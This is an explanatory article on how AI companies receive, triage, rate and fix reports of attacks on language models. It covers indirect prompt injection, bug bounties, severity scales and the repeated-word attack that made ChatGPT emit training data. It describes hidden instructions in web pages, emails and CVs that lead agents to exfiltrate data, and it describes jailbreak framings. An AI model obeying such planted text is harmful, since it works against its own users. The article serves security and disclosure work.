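# How findings about attacks on language models are turned into defences

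## What counts as a vulnerability in a language model

A large language model is a program that continues a passage of text by repeatedly computing which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next and adding one. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell these models as chat assistants and, increasingly, as software that reads a customer's mail, searches the web and runs code. Security researchers attack these products to find flaws. Some do so with the owner's permission, which is called red teaming. Others work uninvited, and many companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws through programmes called bug bounties. Researchers normally follow coordinated disclosure, reporting a flaw privately and publishing it after the company has had time to fix it.

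A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that someone could use to cause harm. An exploit is one way of using that flaw, and one vulnerability can have many exploits. A mitigation is a change that makes an attack harder or less harmful without necessarily removing the flaw. Because most commercial models run on the provider's own computers, the provider can often apply a server-side fix without users installing anything.

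In ordinary software, a vulnerability is usually in a specific part of the code, such as a missing password check, and a programmer can correct it there. A language model consists of billions of numbers set by training, with no equivalent place to make the correction. Attackers also use the same ability that customers pay for, which is the model's ability to follow instructions in plain language. This makes it harder to say what the flaw is, or whether there is one.

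### The parts of a chat product

Suppose someone asks an email assistant whether any of this morning's emails need an answer today. An ordinary program, the application, assembles a long text for the model. The text begins with the system instructions (also known as the system prompt), which the developer wrote and the user normally does not see. They specify the assistant's name, its tone and what it must refuse. The application then adds descriptions of the available tools, such as one that searches the mailbox and one that sends a message, followed by the earlier conversation and the user's question. Many products also search a collection of documents at this point and paste in the passages that match.

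The model's output is also text. When that text is formatted as a tool request, the application runs the tool, adds the result (here, the emails themselves) to the end of the model's input, and runs the model again. After a few rounds, the model outputs an answer, which a browser or phone app displays as a formatted page with links and pictures. A language model that can use tools and take actions in this way is called an agent.

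The developer's rules, the user's question and a stranger's email all reach the model in a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes. Developers place markers between the parts, and providers train models to give the system instructions more weight than a retrieved page. These measures influence what the model does but do not guarantee it. Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools for AI products, points out that a web browser can separate a page's markup from its text, but a model has no equivalent way to separate the parts of its input. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a researcher at the security company Pillar Security, made a similar argument at a conference in June, that no reliable mechanism enforces different privileges for system prompts, user queries and retrieved content.

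### The kinds of finding

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its rules forbid. For example, if a model refuses to give instructions for making a poison, the user might put the request inside a story about a machine that has no restrictions. A strategy that works across many forbidden requests is called a universal jailbreak. Providers often respond with a classifier, a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as harmful or harmless.

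Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions in place of those of its user or operator. In the direct form, the attacker types the text to the model, as when a visitor to a shop's support bot tells it to ignore the shop's instructions and promise a refund. In the indirect form, the attacker plants the text in something the model will read later. David C's essay *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model does so, which makes the recruiter a victim of the attack despite having used the software normally.

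IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats jailbreaking and prompt injection as distinct techniques that can each aid the other, but early papers used "prompt injection" for both. The distinction is worth keeping because the two attacks harm different people. A jailbreak breaks the provider's rules at the user's request, whereas an indirect injection makes the product act against its user. The usual aim of an indirect injection is exfiltration, which means moving private data to a place the attacker controls.

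Two further kinds of finding are training-data extraction and model stealing. In training-data extraction, an attacker gets a model to reproduce passages it has memorised, such as a private telephone number from a web page in its training set. In model stealing, an attacker copies the model itself. A competitor might send a hosted model a very large number of questions and train a cheaper one on the answers until the two behave alike. OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation for software security, maintains a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. The 2023 version had a separate entry for model theft, but the 2025 and 2026 editions include it in a broader entry on uncontrolled use, according to Respan. That makes sense for copying through queries, since limiting how many requests one customer may send slows this copying as well as spam.

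The last kind is an ordinary software bug in the code around a model. For example, a web interface for chatting with models might accept a file name from a visitor and write the file outside its own folder. The bug would be just as serious in a program that didn't use a language model.

### The first work on indirect injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. That year, Perez and colleagues showed that a typed prompt could divert an application built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, from its assigned task or make it reveal its hidden instructions. Users reported jailbreaks soon after ChatGPT appeared. In all these cases, the attacker was the person typing the prompts.

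In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption. Companies had begun to connect models to search engines and mail programs, and the team asked what would happen if someone other than the user wrote part of the prompt. They named this attack indirect prompt injection and tried it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant built on GPT-4, on code-completion tools, and on applications they built themselves. In Microsoft's Edge browser, Bing Chat ran in a sidebar and could read the page on screen. Instructions hidden on that page in text the user couldn't see changed what the assistant did.

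According to the paper, an attacker can deliver the text by putting it on a website and pushing the site up the search rankings, emailing it to an assistant that processes mail, placing it in a public code library, or tricking people into copying and pasting it themselves. The possible harms include data theft, fraud and false summaries of documents. Another harm, which had no close parallel in earlier attacks on chatbots, is that an assistant that both reads and sends mail could pass the injected text on to the next mailbox, spreading the prompt like a computer worm.

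Greshake and colleagues argued that when a model has access to outside material, processing an untrusted document is analogous to running an untrusted program. This risk is hard to avoid because these assistants are meant to read unfamiliar documents. The team also noticed that an attacker need not script each step. Stating a goal could be enough for the model to work out the necessary persuasion or searches itself. Their demonstrations were qualitative, so they showed that the attack could work but not how often it would. The paper concluded that effective mitigations were lacking at the time.

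### How many recorded flaws need a model

By 2026, enough flaws involving language models had been publicly recorded to count them. Security teams track each known flaw by its CVE, a public identifier, and rate its severity from 0 to 10 using a scoring system called CVSS. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) used such records to separate flaws that depend on a language model from flaws that merely occur near one.

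The study started with the 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software, and matched their names against the affected products in three public vulnerability databases. Removing duplicates left 2,888 vulnerabilities. Five security researchers labelled each one independently and settled disagreements through discussion. For every record, they identified where the attacker's input entered, traced its path through the program, and determined whether a language model had to do something along the way for the attack to succeed.

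The team judged 2,772 of the records unrelated to language models. Another 75 concerned systems that included language models but required no action from the model. The model had to act in 41 cases, about 1.4% of the total.

Vulnerabilities in AI software need careful sorting because many don't depend on a model. A flaw in Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used library for running models, let a doctored model file run an attacker's code on the victim's machine. The code ran while the file was loading, before the model had produced any text, and the underlying mistake (trusting the contents of a packaged file) is far older than language models. An earlier dataset, which selected vulnerabilities by project rather than by mechanism, held 1,229 of them, and a model was a necessary step in only 11.

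Ma and colleagues sorted their 41 cases by what the program did with the model's output:

| What happens to the model's output | Cases |
|---|---|
| The program runs it as code or evaluates it as an expression | 20 |
| The program sends it to a database as a query | 7 |
| It selects a tool, or fills in the tool's settings, for a privileged action | 7 |
| The display renders it unsafely as a web page or formatted text | 4 |
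| Other code parses it and acts on the result | 3 |

In Langroid, a toolkit for building agents, an attacker could get a document-searching agent to write a malicious expression into one field of its search plan. The toolkit evaluated whatever the field contained, which could give the attacker control of the host computer. The programmers would not have let a stranger fill in this field, but they let the model do so even though strangers could influence what it wrote.

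Of the 41 flaws, 21 (51.2%) are rated "critical", the highest severity band. This is less surprising given that nearly half of the cases in the table end with a computer running code chosen by the attacker. Automated repair tools also had more difficulty fixing these 41 flaws than conventional ones.

The count covers only open-source components, so it leaves out hosted products such as ChatGPT. It also misses jailbreaks of commercial models, which would not show up in a search for flaws in software packages. The researchers excluded doubtful cases, so 41 is a minimum. The data show where programmers have found something to repair, which in every row of the table is code that accepted text from a model with too few checks. Whether anyone can correct the model's own tendency to follow the wrong text is a separate question, which security engineers usually approach through an older attack.

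### The comparison with SQL injection

Programs use a language called SQL to query databases. Early web applications built each query by inserting a visitor's input directly into prewritten SQL. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* recounts how people noticed that input containing the right SQL syntax could break out of that query and start a new one. The remedy was the prepared statement, or parameterised query. The programmer fixes the query in advance with placeholders for the data, and the database treats anything put in a placeholder as a value, even if it contains SQL syntax.

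Prompt injection resembles SQL injection in that a system carries out data as an instruction, but David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, thinks it is dangerous to expect the same cure. A database engine performs instructions and stores or compares data, so a parameterised query enforces a distinction that the engine already makes. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Filters that look for injections, training that favours the developer's instructions and labels that mark a passage as data all try to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it. He therefore argues that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.

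He proposes a different comparison, with the "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable", so defences can only make attacks less likely and less harmful. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

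Better training can lower the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve their goal in a given test. A low rate does not replace a guarantee, because attackers are not limited to the attempts in the test. In an adaptive attack, they design their attempts with knowledge of the defence and can try again after each failure. David C is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He hedges his conclusion ("may never", "a good chance"), and it concerns current models. His premise would not hold for an architecture that enforced privileges inside the model.

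OWASP takes the same view in its 2026 list, published in August. Its entry on prompt injection says that no clean equivalent to a parameterised query exists, as Respan reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP advises developers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model may do and what its outputs can reach. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the document directly: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." The agreement carries some weight because hundreds of practitioners contributed to the list. But it is hardly independent confirmation, since David C cites OWASP's earlier ranking in his essay and both arguments rest on the same fact about how models process text.

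For this edition of its ranking, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The incidents made up a quarter of the ranking's weight, and a vote among practitioners made up the rest. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have fallen out of the top ten by number of incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. Invicti, which sells security testing, takes the low count as a sign that the defences are working. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried injection or if victims never found out, and the incident data can't show which explanation is correct.

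The NCSC essay and the OWASP list both locate the danger in what a misled model can reach, so the count doesn't have to be high under either. David C says the worst case of an injection is whatever would happen if the attacker had direct use of the model's tools. Two products built on the same model can therefore react identically to a hidden sentence, yet the company that receives the report may face a very different problem with each. A summariser without tools prints something odd, while an assistant with access to a user's mailbox may send its contents to a stranger.

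## Receiving a report and deciding whether to accept it

Someone who discovers that an AI assistant will send a user's messages to a stranger has to tell the company that runs it. The company's staff then triage the report by checking whether the behaviour is real, deciding whether it is a problem they handle, and ranking it against other reports. AI companies still disagree about nearly all of these steps, most of which software companies settled decades ago.

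### Finding somewhere to send it

A vulnerability disclosure programme tells researchers what they may test and where to send their findings but, unlike a bug bounty, doesn't pay them. In a University of Edinburgh study, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) counted how many AI companies offer either kind of programme.

The team took its list of companies from nine product categories maintained by Gartner, a market research firm. After merging duplicates, they had 264 vendors, including model providers, app makers and data-science platforms but not firms that only put a chatbot on their website. The researchers looked for a policy from each vendor in its site's security.txt file (a standard place for reporting instructions), on the main bounty platforms and through search engines. They pulled out every passage about AI. Two of them independently labelled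 a sample of 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The team used archived copies to track changes up to August 2025.

In a study of 264 companies, researchers could find no reporting channel at 96 (36%). About 40% ran a bounty, 16% ran an unpaid programme, and 21 companies (8%) gave only a contact address. AI risks were mentioned by 48 companies (18%). Among model providers, 48% mentioned AI risks and 8% lacked a channel. The team may have missed a few addresses, but someone trying to report a finding would have had the same trouble locating them.

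Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three profiles:

- **Proactive (46 companies).** Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, ask for AI reports and explain which ones count. Another 29, such as Amazon and Apple, add AI products or flaws to an existing list with little explanation. The other eight direct AI issues to a separate, unpaid channel.
- **Silent (115 companies).** Their policies don't mention AI. They may still accept reports: Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run code.
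- **Restrictive (103 companies).** These are the 96 without a channel and seven, such as Tripadvisor, that refuse AI reports outright.

The paper's counts don't quite agree, since 46 proactive companies and seven refusals make 53, not 48. Its company profiles are also partly out of date. Piao and colleagues list OpenAI among the eight companies with a separate unpaid channel, but OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety issues in March 2026.

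A company may have an address for safety reports and still not answer them. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, sent a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI (now SpaceXAI) in October 2025, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that he received only an automated reply. They also tried the feedback buttons in Google's products, where Google prefers to receive such reports. A user can mark a response as unsafe but can't describe the method that produced it, and gets no acknowledgement.

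In September 2025, the NCSC and the UK's AI Security Institute considered how far ordinary disclosure practice could apply to "safeguard bypasses", their term for attacks such as jailbreaks. They proposed two kinds of programme, one paid and one unpaid, modelled on those that software companies already use. According to Rowe, in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, they advised developers to have mature security management in place first, because otherwise staff might mishandle the reports. They also wanted developers to deal with the weaknesses they could find themselves before inviting outsiders. They warned, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, that triage could be expensive and that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer.

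### Protecting the person who reports

Testing someone else's system can break computer-crime laws, and it often breaks the provider's terms of use. Many companies therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the programme's rules. Piao and colleagues found such a promise in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that did not.

A researcher who gets a model to produce harmful text violates the company's usage policy, and if the company excludes jailbreaks from its security programme, the programme's safe harbour may not protect that researcher. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this deters some people from reporting at all. Government advice has moved towards more protection. In July 2026, agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the Netherlands published CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability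 Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which includes safe-harbour language, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026).

### What a usable report contains

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, because the software normally picks each token partly at random. The provider may also have changed the model or its filters between attempts. A screenshot of one successful attack is therefore of little use to engineers. Five vendors in the Edinburgh study cited poor reproducibility as a reason for excluding AI findings.

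The engineers first need to know which system the researcher was using. "Claude" could mean several model families and versions, with or without extended reasoning, reached through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or another company's product. Each combination may have different system instructions, tools and filters. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that most collected only the model's name or left the details to a free-text box. Developers told the team that they also needed the version, the access channel and the user's location, which can determine what law applies.

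A good report on the email assistant might state that a planted message caused it to send the contents of another email to an outside address. It would give the date and the setup, here the web version with default settings and the mailbox connected. It would also give counts, say 14 of 20 fresh conversations with the planted message and none of 20 without it. The researcher would use only accounts they owned. The report would end with the harm demonstrated, in this case private mail leaving the account without the user's approval. Conversation identifiers would let staff find the exact exchanges, and the NCSC and the AI Security Institute recommend unique IDs for this reason.

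The number of trials behind a reported success rate matters as much as the rate itself. OpenAI (2026) accepts a prompt injection into its safety bounty only if the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time. Five successes in ten attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 81%, so the true rate could be well below that threshold. With 50 successes in 100 attempts, the interval narrows to roughly 40% to 60%. A researcher whose attack works about half the time should therefore run many more trials than one whose attack nearly always works.

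Long forms get companies better information but discourage people from filling them in. Longpre and colleagues compared forms that ranged from 7 fields, on OpenAI's security form, to 53, on that of MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attack techniques. Recipients said that knowing whether the researcher had already published the flaw, or was about to, was critical for deciding what to handle first. Only two forms included this question, those of Google and of CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated software disclosures since 1988.

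A standard format could also spare researchers from filing the same report many times. A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, but developers rarely pass reports to competitors, so whoever finds it has to notify each company separately. According to Piao and colleagues, the earlier paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) called for standardised reports, legal protection for researchers and ways to relay findings along the supply chain.

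FLARE-AI is a working form that grew out of that proposal, and its designers consulted 49 people at 32 organisations. Users first answer three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs them to the proper authorities and does not accept the material, since possessing it even as evidence may be a crime. Everyone else completes six required fields, with up to 30 available, and receives a machine-readable report to send to whichever developers, coordinators and databases they choose.

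Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released the tool in July as a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). CERT/CC staff told Carnegie Mellon University that they plan to feed the reports into their own disclosure process and could then issue CVE identifiers. The designers have improved the form after watching security researchers use it to report real flaws, but they have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

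### Deciding what is in scope

Once staff can reproduce a behaviour, they have to decide whether it falls under the programme at all. Piao and colleagues collected 140 statements from company policies about particular kinds of AI finding and recorded whether each put the finding in or out of scope. A selection shows how much depends on the kind:

| Kind of finding | Mentions | In scope | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
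| Access to data the attacker should not reach | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying the model) | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreak | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 7 | 1 | 14% |

The percentages are shares of mentions rather than companies, so "90%" for model extraction means nine of ten mentions and excludes the more than 200 vendors that never mention AI. With numbers this small, one company changing its policy could move a figure by ten points or more. The paper is also inconsistent about two of the percentages. Its text in one place gives 42% for harmful output, but the counts work out to 45%, and its introduction gives 17% for hallucination, but the counts work out to 14%.

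The order of the rows fits the view that only the outcome matters. If a stranger obtains a customer's records, the harm to the customer and the company's duty to prevent it are the same whether the attacker used SQL or a sentence hidden in an email. A rule based on outcomes also doesn't need rewriting each time someone invents a new technique. Most companies seem to work this way. When policies described an AI flaw by the security property it broke, such as authorisation or system integrity, they accepted it in 29 of 32 mentions. A researcher can take advantage of this by describing the stolen data first and mentioning injection later in the report.

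Companies that exclude jailbreaks and harmful output from their bounties argue that misuse is often inherent in a feature. A tool that writes a persuasive letter for a charity can write one for a fraudster, and there is no programming mistake to correct. Any filter strict enough to stop the fraudster will also stop some charities, so the company must decide how strict to make it for the product as a whole. A bounty suits flaws that someone can find and fix one at a time. If an attack can be reworded endlessly, the company could pay for each version and still be no safer. OpenAI has argued that such problems "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Google adds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session.

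Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute the part about fixing. They point to methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. In June 2026, Anthropic used a filter to block more than 99% of attempts with one reported technique within about two weeks, but the filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often, so the case gives each side some support. The argument from inherent misuse is most convincing when a user requests text they could have found elsewhere. It is much weaker when an agent sends away its user's files, because the company chose what the agent can read and where it can send things.

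A company can accept all this and still turn a report away, as Google did with Antigravity, an agent that writes and runs code. Google built Antigravity on code licensed from a company called Windsurf. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported vulnerabilities to Windsurf in May 2025. When Antigravity came out that November, he found they were still there, and he described five flaws in Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*. As other researchers sent in reports, Google began to list problems publicly. Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, noted that the list included data exfiltration and code execution through injections that reached the tool's browser agent. Google labelled these "known issues" that it was working on, which made them ineligible for a bounty.

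Both issues belong in scope if judged by their outcome, and Google did not deny that they were flaws. Bounty programmes normally pay only for flaws the company doesn't already know about, and without that rule Google might have paid dozens of people for the same discovery. But the label also removed the reward for looking closely at a product that people were already using. Google still accepted a report from Pillar Security on 6 January 2026 about another Antigravity flaw, which let an injection run code even in the tool's Secure Mode. CyberScoop reported that Google patched the flaw on 28 February and paid a bounty. That fix doesn't show what happened to the two issues listed in November.

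### Rating severity

Engineers have limited time to work on accepted reports, so staff rate how serious each one is. CVSS, the usual scale for software, calculates a score from multiple-choice questions about a flaw, such as whether the attacker needs an account, whether the victim has to click on something, and how far the attack compromises the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Attack complexity can only be "low" or "high", and "low" means that the attacker can expect repeatable success.

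Suppose an injection works in 30% of attempts. If the attacker can try ten times and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If the injection arrives by email and the victim will open only one such email, the chance stays at 30%. An attacker who writes to 100,000 people may not care about the odds for any one of them. CVSS has no place to record the success rate or the number of attempts available, so two careful analysts could score the same flaw differently. CVSS also scores jailbreaks poorly. A model that explains how to make a poison has exposed no data and damaged no system, so the jailbreak would get a base score of zero.

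Microsoft's *Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, in use by 2024, rates a prompt injection by what the attacker gains and what the victim has to do, without a numerical score. An injection that takes another user's data or performs privileged actions on their behalf is "critical" if it needs no action from that user and "important" if it needs one or more clicks. If the attacker can only influence the model's output, Microsoft handles the report through a separate process for content issues.

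The guide rates other attacks by who is affected and how sensitive the information is. Poisoning a model's training data is rated critical if the model serves other users, but low if only the attacker sees the results. Copying a model is critical if the model is confidential and low if it is public. Extracting the system prompt is out of scope, so Microsoft does not treat hidden instructions as a secret worth defending.

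The guide's approach is close to the view that only outcomes matter, and it lets staff rate most reports quickly. It treats probability loosely. Staff also consider how easy an attack is, but the guide sets no success rate for injections. For attacks that infer private training data, it requires the attacker to reach a "sufficient" level of confidence but does not define that level.

In June 2026 there was still no common scale for rating jailbreaks, and a disagreement over one led Anthropic to suspend two models. Amazon researchers had got Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its sister model on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality.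 It then found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and judged the jailbreak minor. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but anyone with access to the other models could check the comparison. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

Soon afterwards Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which it had begun to develop with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Staff score a jailbreak on four points:

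- **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different tasks or targets it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how much skill and effort an attack takes once someone knows the technique. A method that works on the first or second try scores higher than one that needs many retries, so this is where the success rate comes in.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

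The total sets a minimum level. Staff can raise the level, for example when no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging library. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that led a model to find it just before then would have rated as serious. Today the same output would rate 0, because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw.

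A rating can change while the model's behaviour stays the same, as it should if the aim is to measure added danger. Because the rating scale takes discoverability into account, a technique scores lower while a trusted researcher keeps it confidential than it does after publication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the scale, but they object that developers still grade reports about their own products and have a reputational reason to grade them low. They would let independent experts hear appeals. In 2025, the NCSC and the AI Security Institute left open the harder question of how to judge a bypass without knowing where someone will deploy the model.

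### What companies pay for

A security bounty pays for ways to reach data or systems that should be closed to the attacker. A safety bounty pays for ways to make a model do something harmful, even if no access control fails. The two overlap where agents are involved, and OpenAI lets the staff of its two programmes pass reports between them. The largest companies divide the ground differently:

| Company and programme | Accepts | Leaves out |
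|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety bounty | Injections that reliably hijack a user's agent; other harmful actions by agents; leaks of proprietary information; ways around account restrictions | Jailbreaks, apart from occasional private campaigns |
| Anthropic, model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks that yield detailed information on biological threats | Narrow jailbreaks; ordinary software bugs, which have their own channel |
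| Anthropic, cyber jailbreak channel (unpaid) | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 that help with cyberattacks | Other kinds of harm |
| Google, AI bounty | Three of the four kinds of prompt attack that Google defines | Jailbreaks and other content problems |
| Microsoft, security triage | AI flaws with a security impact on users, data or models | Content issues, which Microsoft assesses separately; system-prompt extraction |

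OpenAI's safety bounty is closer to a security bounty than its name suggests. Its leading category is attacks on a user by a third party, and it pays nothing for a jailbreak that only makes the model rude. OpenAI may also reward a finding outside its listed categories, case by case, if it leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The requirement for remediation steps returns to the older idea of a bug as something an engineer can fix.

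Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that bypasses the company's classifiers and gets the model to answer a set of harmful biological questions. Accepted participants receive free access to a test version of the model, and the payment depends on how detailed and accurate the answers are. Most policies exclude this kind of finding, and Anthropic pays for it only where the possible harm is extreme and the test is the same for everyone.

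Rewards elsewhere don't suggest that companies consider AI flaws less important than conventional ones. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounties that publish rewards for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of comparable severity, and four paid less. None paid more than the top reward for a conventional flaw.

Anthropic requires participants in its paid biological programme to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they may not reveal even a resolved jailbreak without the company's consent. OpenAI's biological campaigns have similar terms. There is a reason for this secrecy, since a working jailbreak published before it is fixed could help someone build a weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that but argue that the agreements go further than the danger requires. For instance, the agreements leave it unclear whether a researcher may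 warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

Anthropic's unpaid cyber channel requires no such agreement. Researchers may tell other affected companies and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to the political pressure that followed the June suspension, though the company may also consider leaked biological instructions harder to contain than a leaked software exploit. They know of no formal route for a researcher who finds a biological jailbreak and won't sign. In their experience, such researchers get a report through by knowing someone on the right team.

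## Telling the attack apart from the flaw behind it

When a company accepts a report of a successful attack, its engineers need to find out why the attack worked before choosing a fix, because the same flaw may allow other attacks that nobody has reported. They call this step root-cause analysis. In a language model, they may trace the flaw to how the company trained it, as happened in 2023 after researchers got ChatGPT to recite text from its training data.

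### How the researchers found it

On 11 July 2023, Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind was working on an unrelated paper when he noticed that if ChatGPT was asked to repeat a word many times, it would do so several hundred times and then produce other text, most of it nonsense. Other people noticed the same behaviour that summer and treated it as a curiosity. On 31 July, Nasr's team compared some of the output with The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, and found long passages that appeared in both.

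Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) sent OpenAI a draft of *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* on 30 August, waited the customary 90 days and published it on 28 November. OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so to show that the output was training data, they merged four public training sets into a nine-terabyte collection and built a 45-terabyte index to search it. They counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 tokens in a row (about 38 words) matched the collection exactly. To set that threshold, they looked for chance matches between an older training set and news articles written after it. Apart from quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that number to be safe.

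With $200 worth of queries, the team recovered more than 10,000 different passages, totalling several megabytes. The longest was over 4,000 characters. ChatGPT produced memorised text at about 150 times the rate the team measured when it was behaving normally. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as telephone numbers and email addresses. They estimated that an attacker with a larger budget could extract about a gigabyte, but the estimate depends on ChatGPT resembling a much smaller open model.

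### Two flaws under one attack

The researchers distinguished the exploit, a prompt asking ChatGPT to repeat a word, from the two vulnerabilities it used. The first was that ChatGPT had memorised part of its training text. The second was that it could stop responding like the assistant it had been trained to be, which the team called divergence. A company first trains a model to continue text from the web and other sources, then trains it to behave as a helpful assistant, a stage known as alignment. When ChatGPT diverged, it went back to continuing text.

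A filter that rejects prompts with repeated words stops the exploit but leaves both vulnerabilities in place. The team compared it to a firewall that blocks requests containing one database command while the website behind it remains open to SQL injection.

Alignment had also made the memorised text hard to detect. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted and gave ChatGPT all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly. A related model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation completed 75%. This is the standard test for memorisation, so a company that ran it only on the finished chatbot would have concluded that there was little to worry about.

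The team could describe divergence but could only guess at its cause. In the sibling model, once a single-token word had appeared about 250 times, the chance of another repetition fell from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% even after thousands of repetitions. The researchers suspected that a long run of one token came to resemble the marker that separates documents in the training data, which would make the model start afresh.

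*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) later traced a mechanism of this kind in several open models, using Meta's LLaMA 2 as the main example. For each token, a language model calculates how much attention to give the tokens before it. Models usually give a lot of attention to the first token, which appears to help them write fluently. In LLaMA 2, the first layer marks the first token, and one or two neurons in the next layer respond by making that token's internal values very large, which attracts attention to it in later layers.

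The first layer has no direct information about a token's position. It identifies the opening token as the one with no different token to attend to. In a long run of identical tokens, the later copies look much like an opening token, so the model treats them as opening tokens too and its output goes wrong. The paper proves that, as the repetitions increase, the model's internal representation of the last copy converges to that of the same token alone.

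This explanation led to a patch inside the model that holds the responsible neuron at its normal value for every token after the first. Yona and colleagues tested the patch on three open models with five benchmarks each, and scores changed by between −1.83 and +0.97 points. They call the changes negligible, which is fair for the two LLaMA models overall, but Mistral scored slightly worse on all five benchmarks. They also found inputs without exact repetition that set off the same neurons, which confirmed that a repetition filter misses the cause. The researchers still don't know why this confusion leads a model to recite training data, and the memorised text remains in the model after the patch.

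### What became of the filter

OpenAI chose to filter repetition. Breitenbach and Wood worked on security at Dropbox, a file-storage company that uses OpenAI's models in its products. In *Bye Bye Bye* (2024), they report that on 4 January 2024 they first saw OpenAI reject a prompt for repeating a single token. The filter's scope matched the 2023 paper, which had reported that only single-token words made ChatGPT diverge.

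Within days, Dropbox found that repeating a sequence of more than one token could also work, on GPT-4 as well as GPT-3.5. It told OpenAI on 24 January, and by 29 January the filter blocked those prompts too. Dropbox had weaker evidence than the original paper. Its GPT-3.5 output matched a software manual in four stretches. The longest was 43 tokens, just under the 50-token threshold. But OpenAI, which knows what it trained on, confirmed that both findings were leaks of training data.

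OpenAI had built the first filter around the inputs that the researchers reported as successful, but a list of successful inputs includes only what people have tried. OpenAI would have had to widen the filter again for any new variant, and some attacks involve no repetition.

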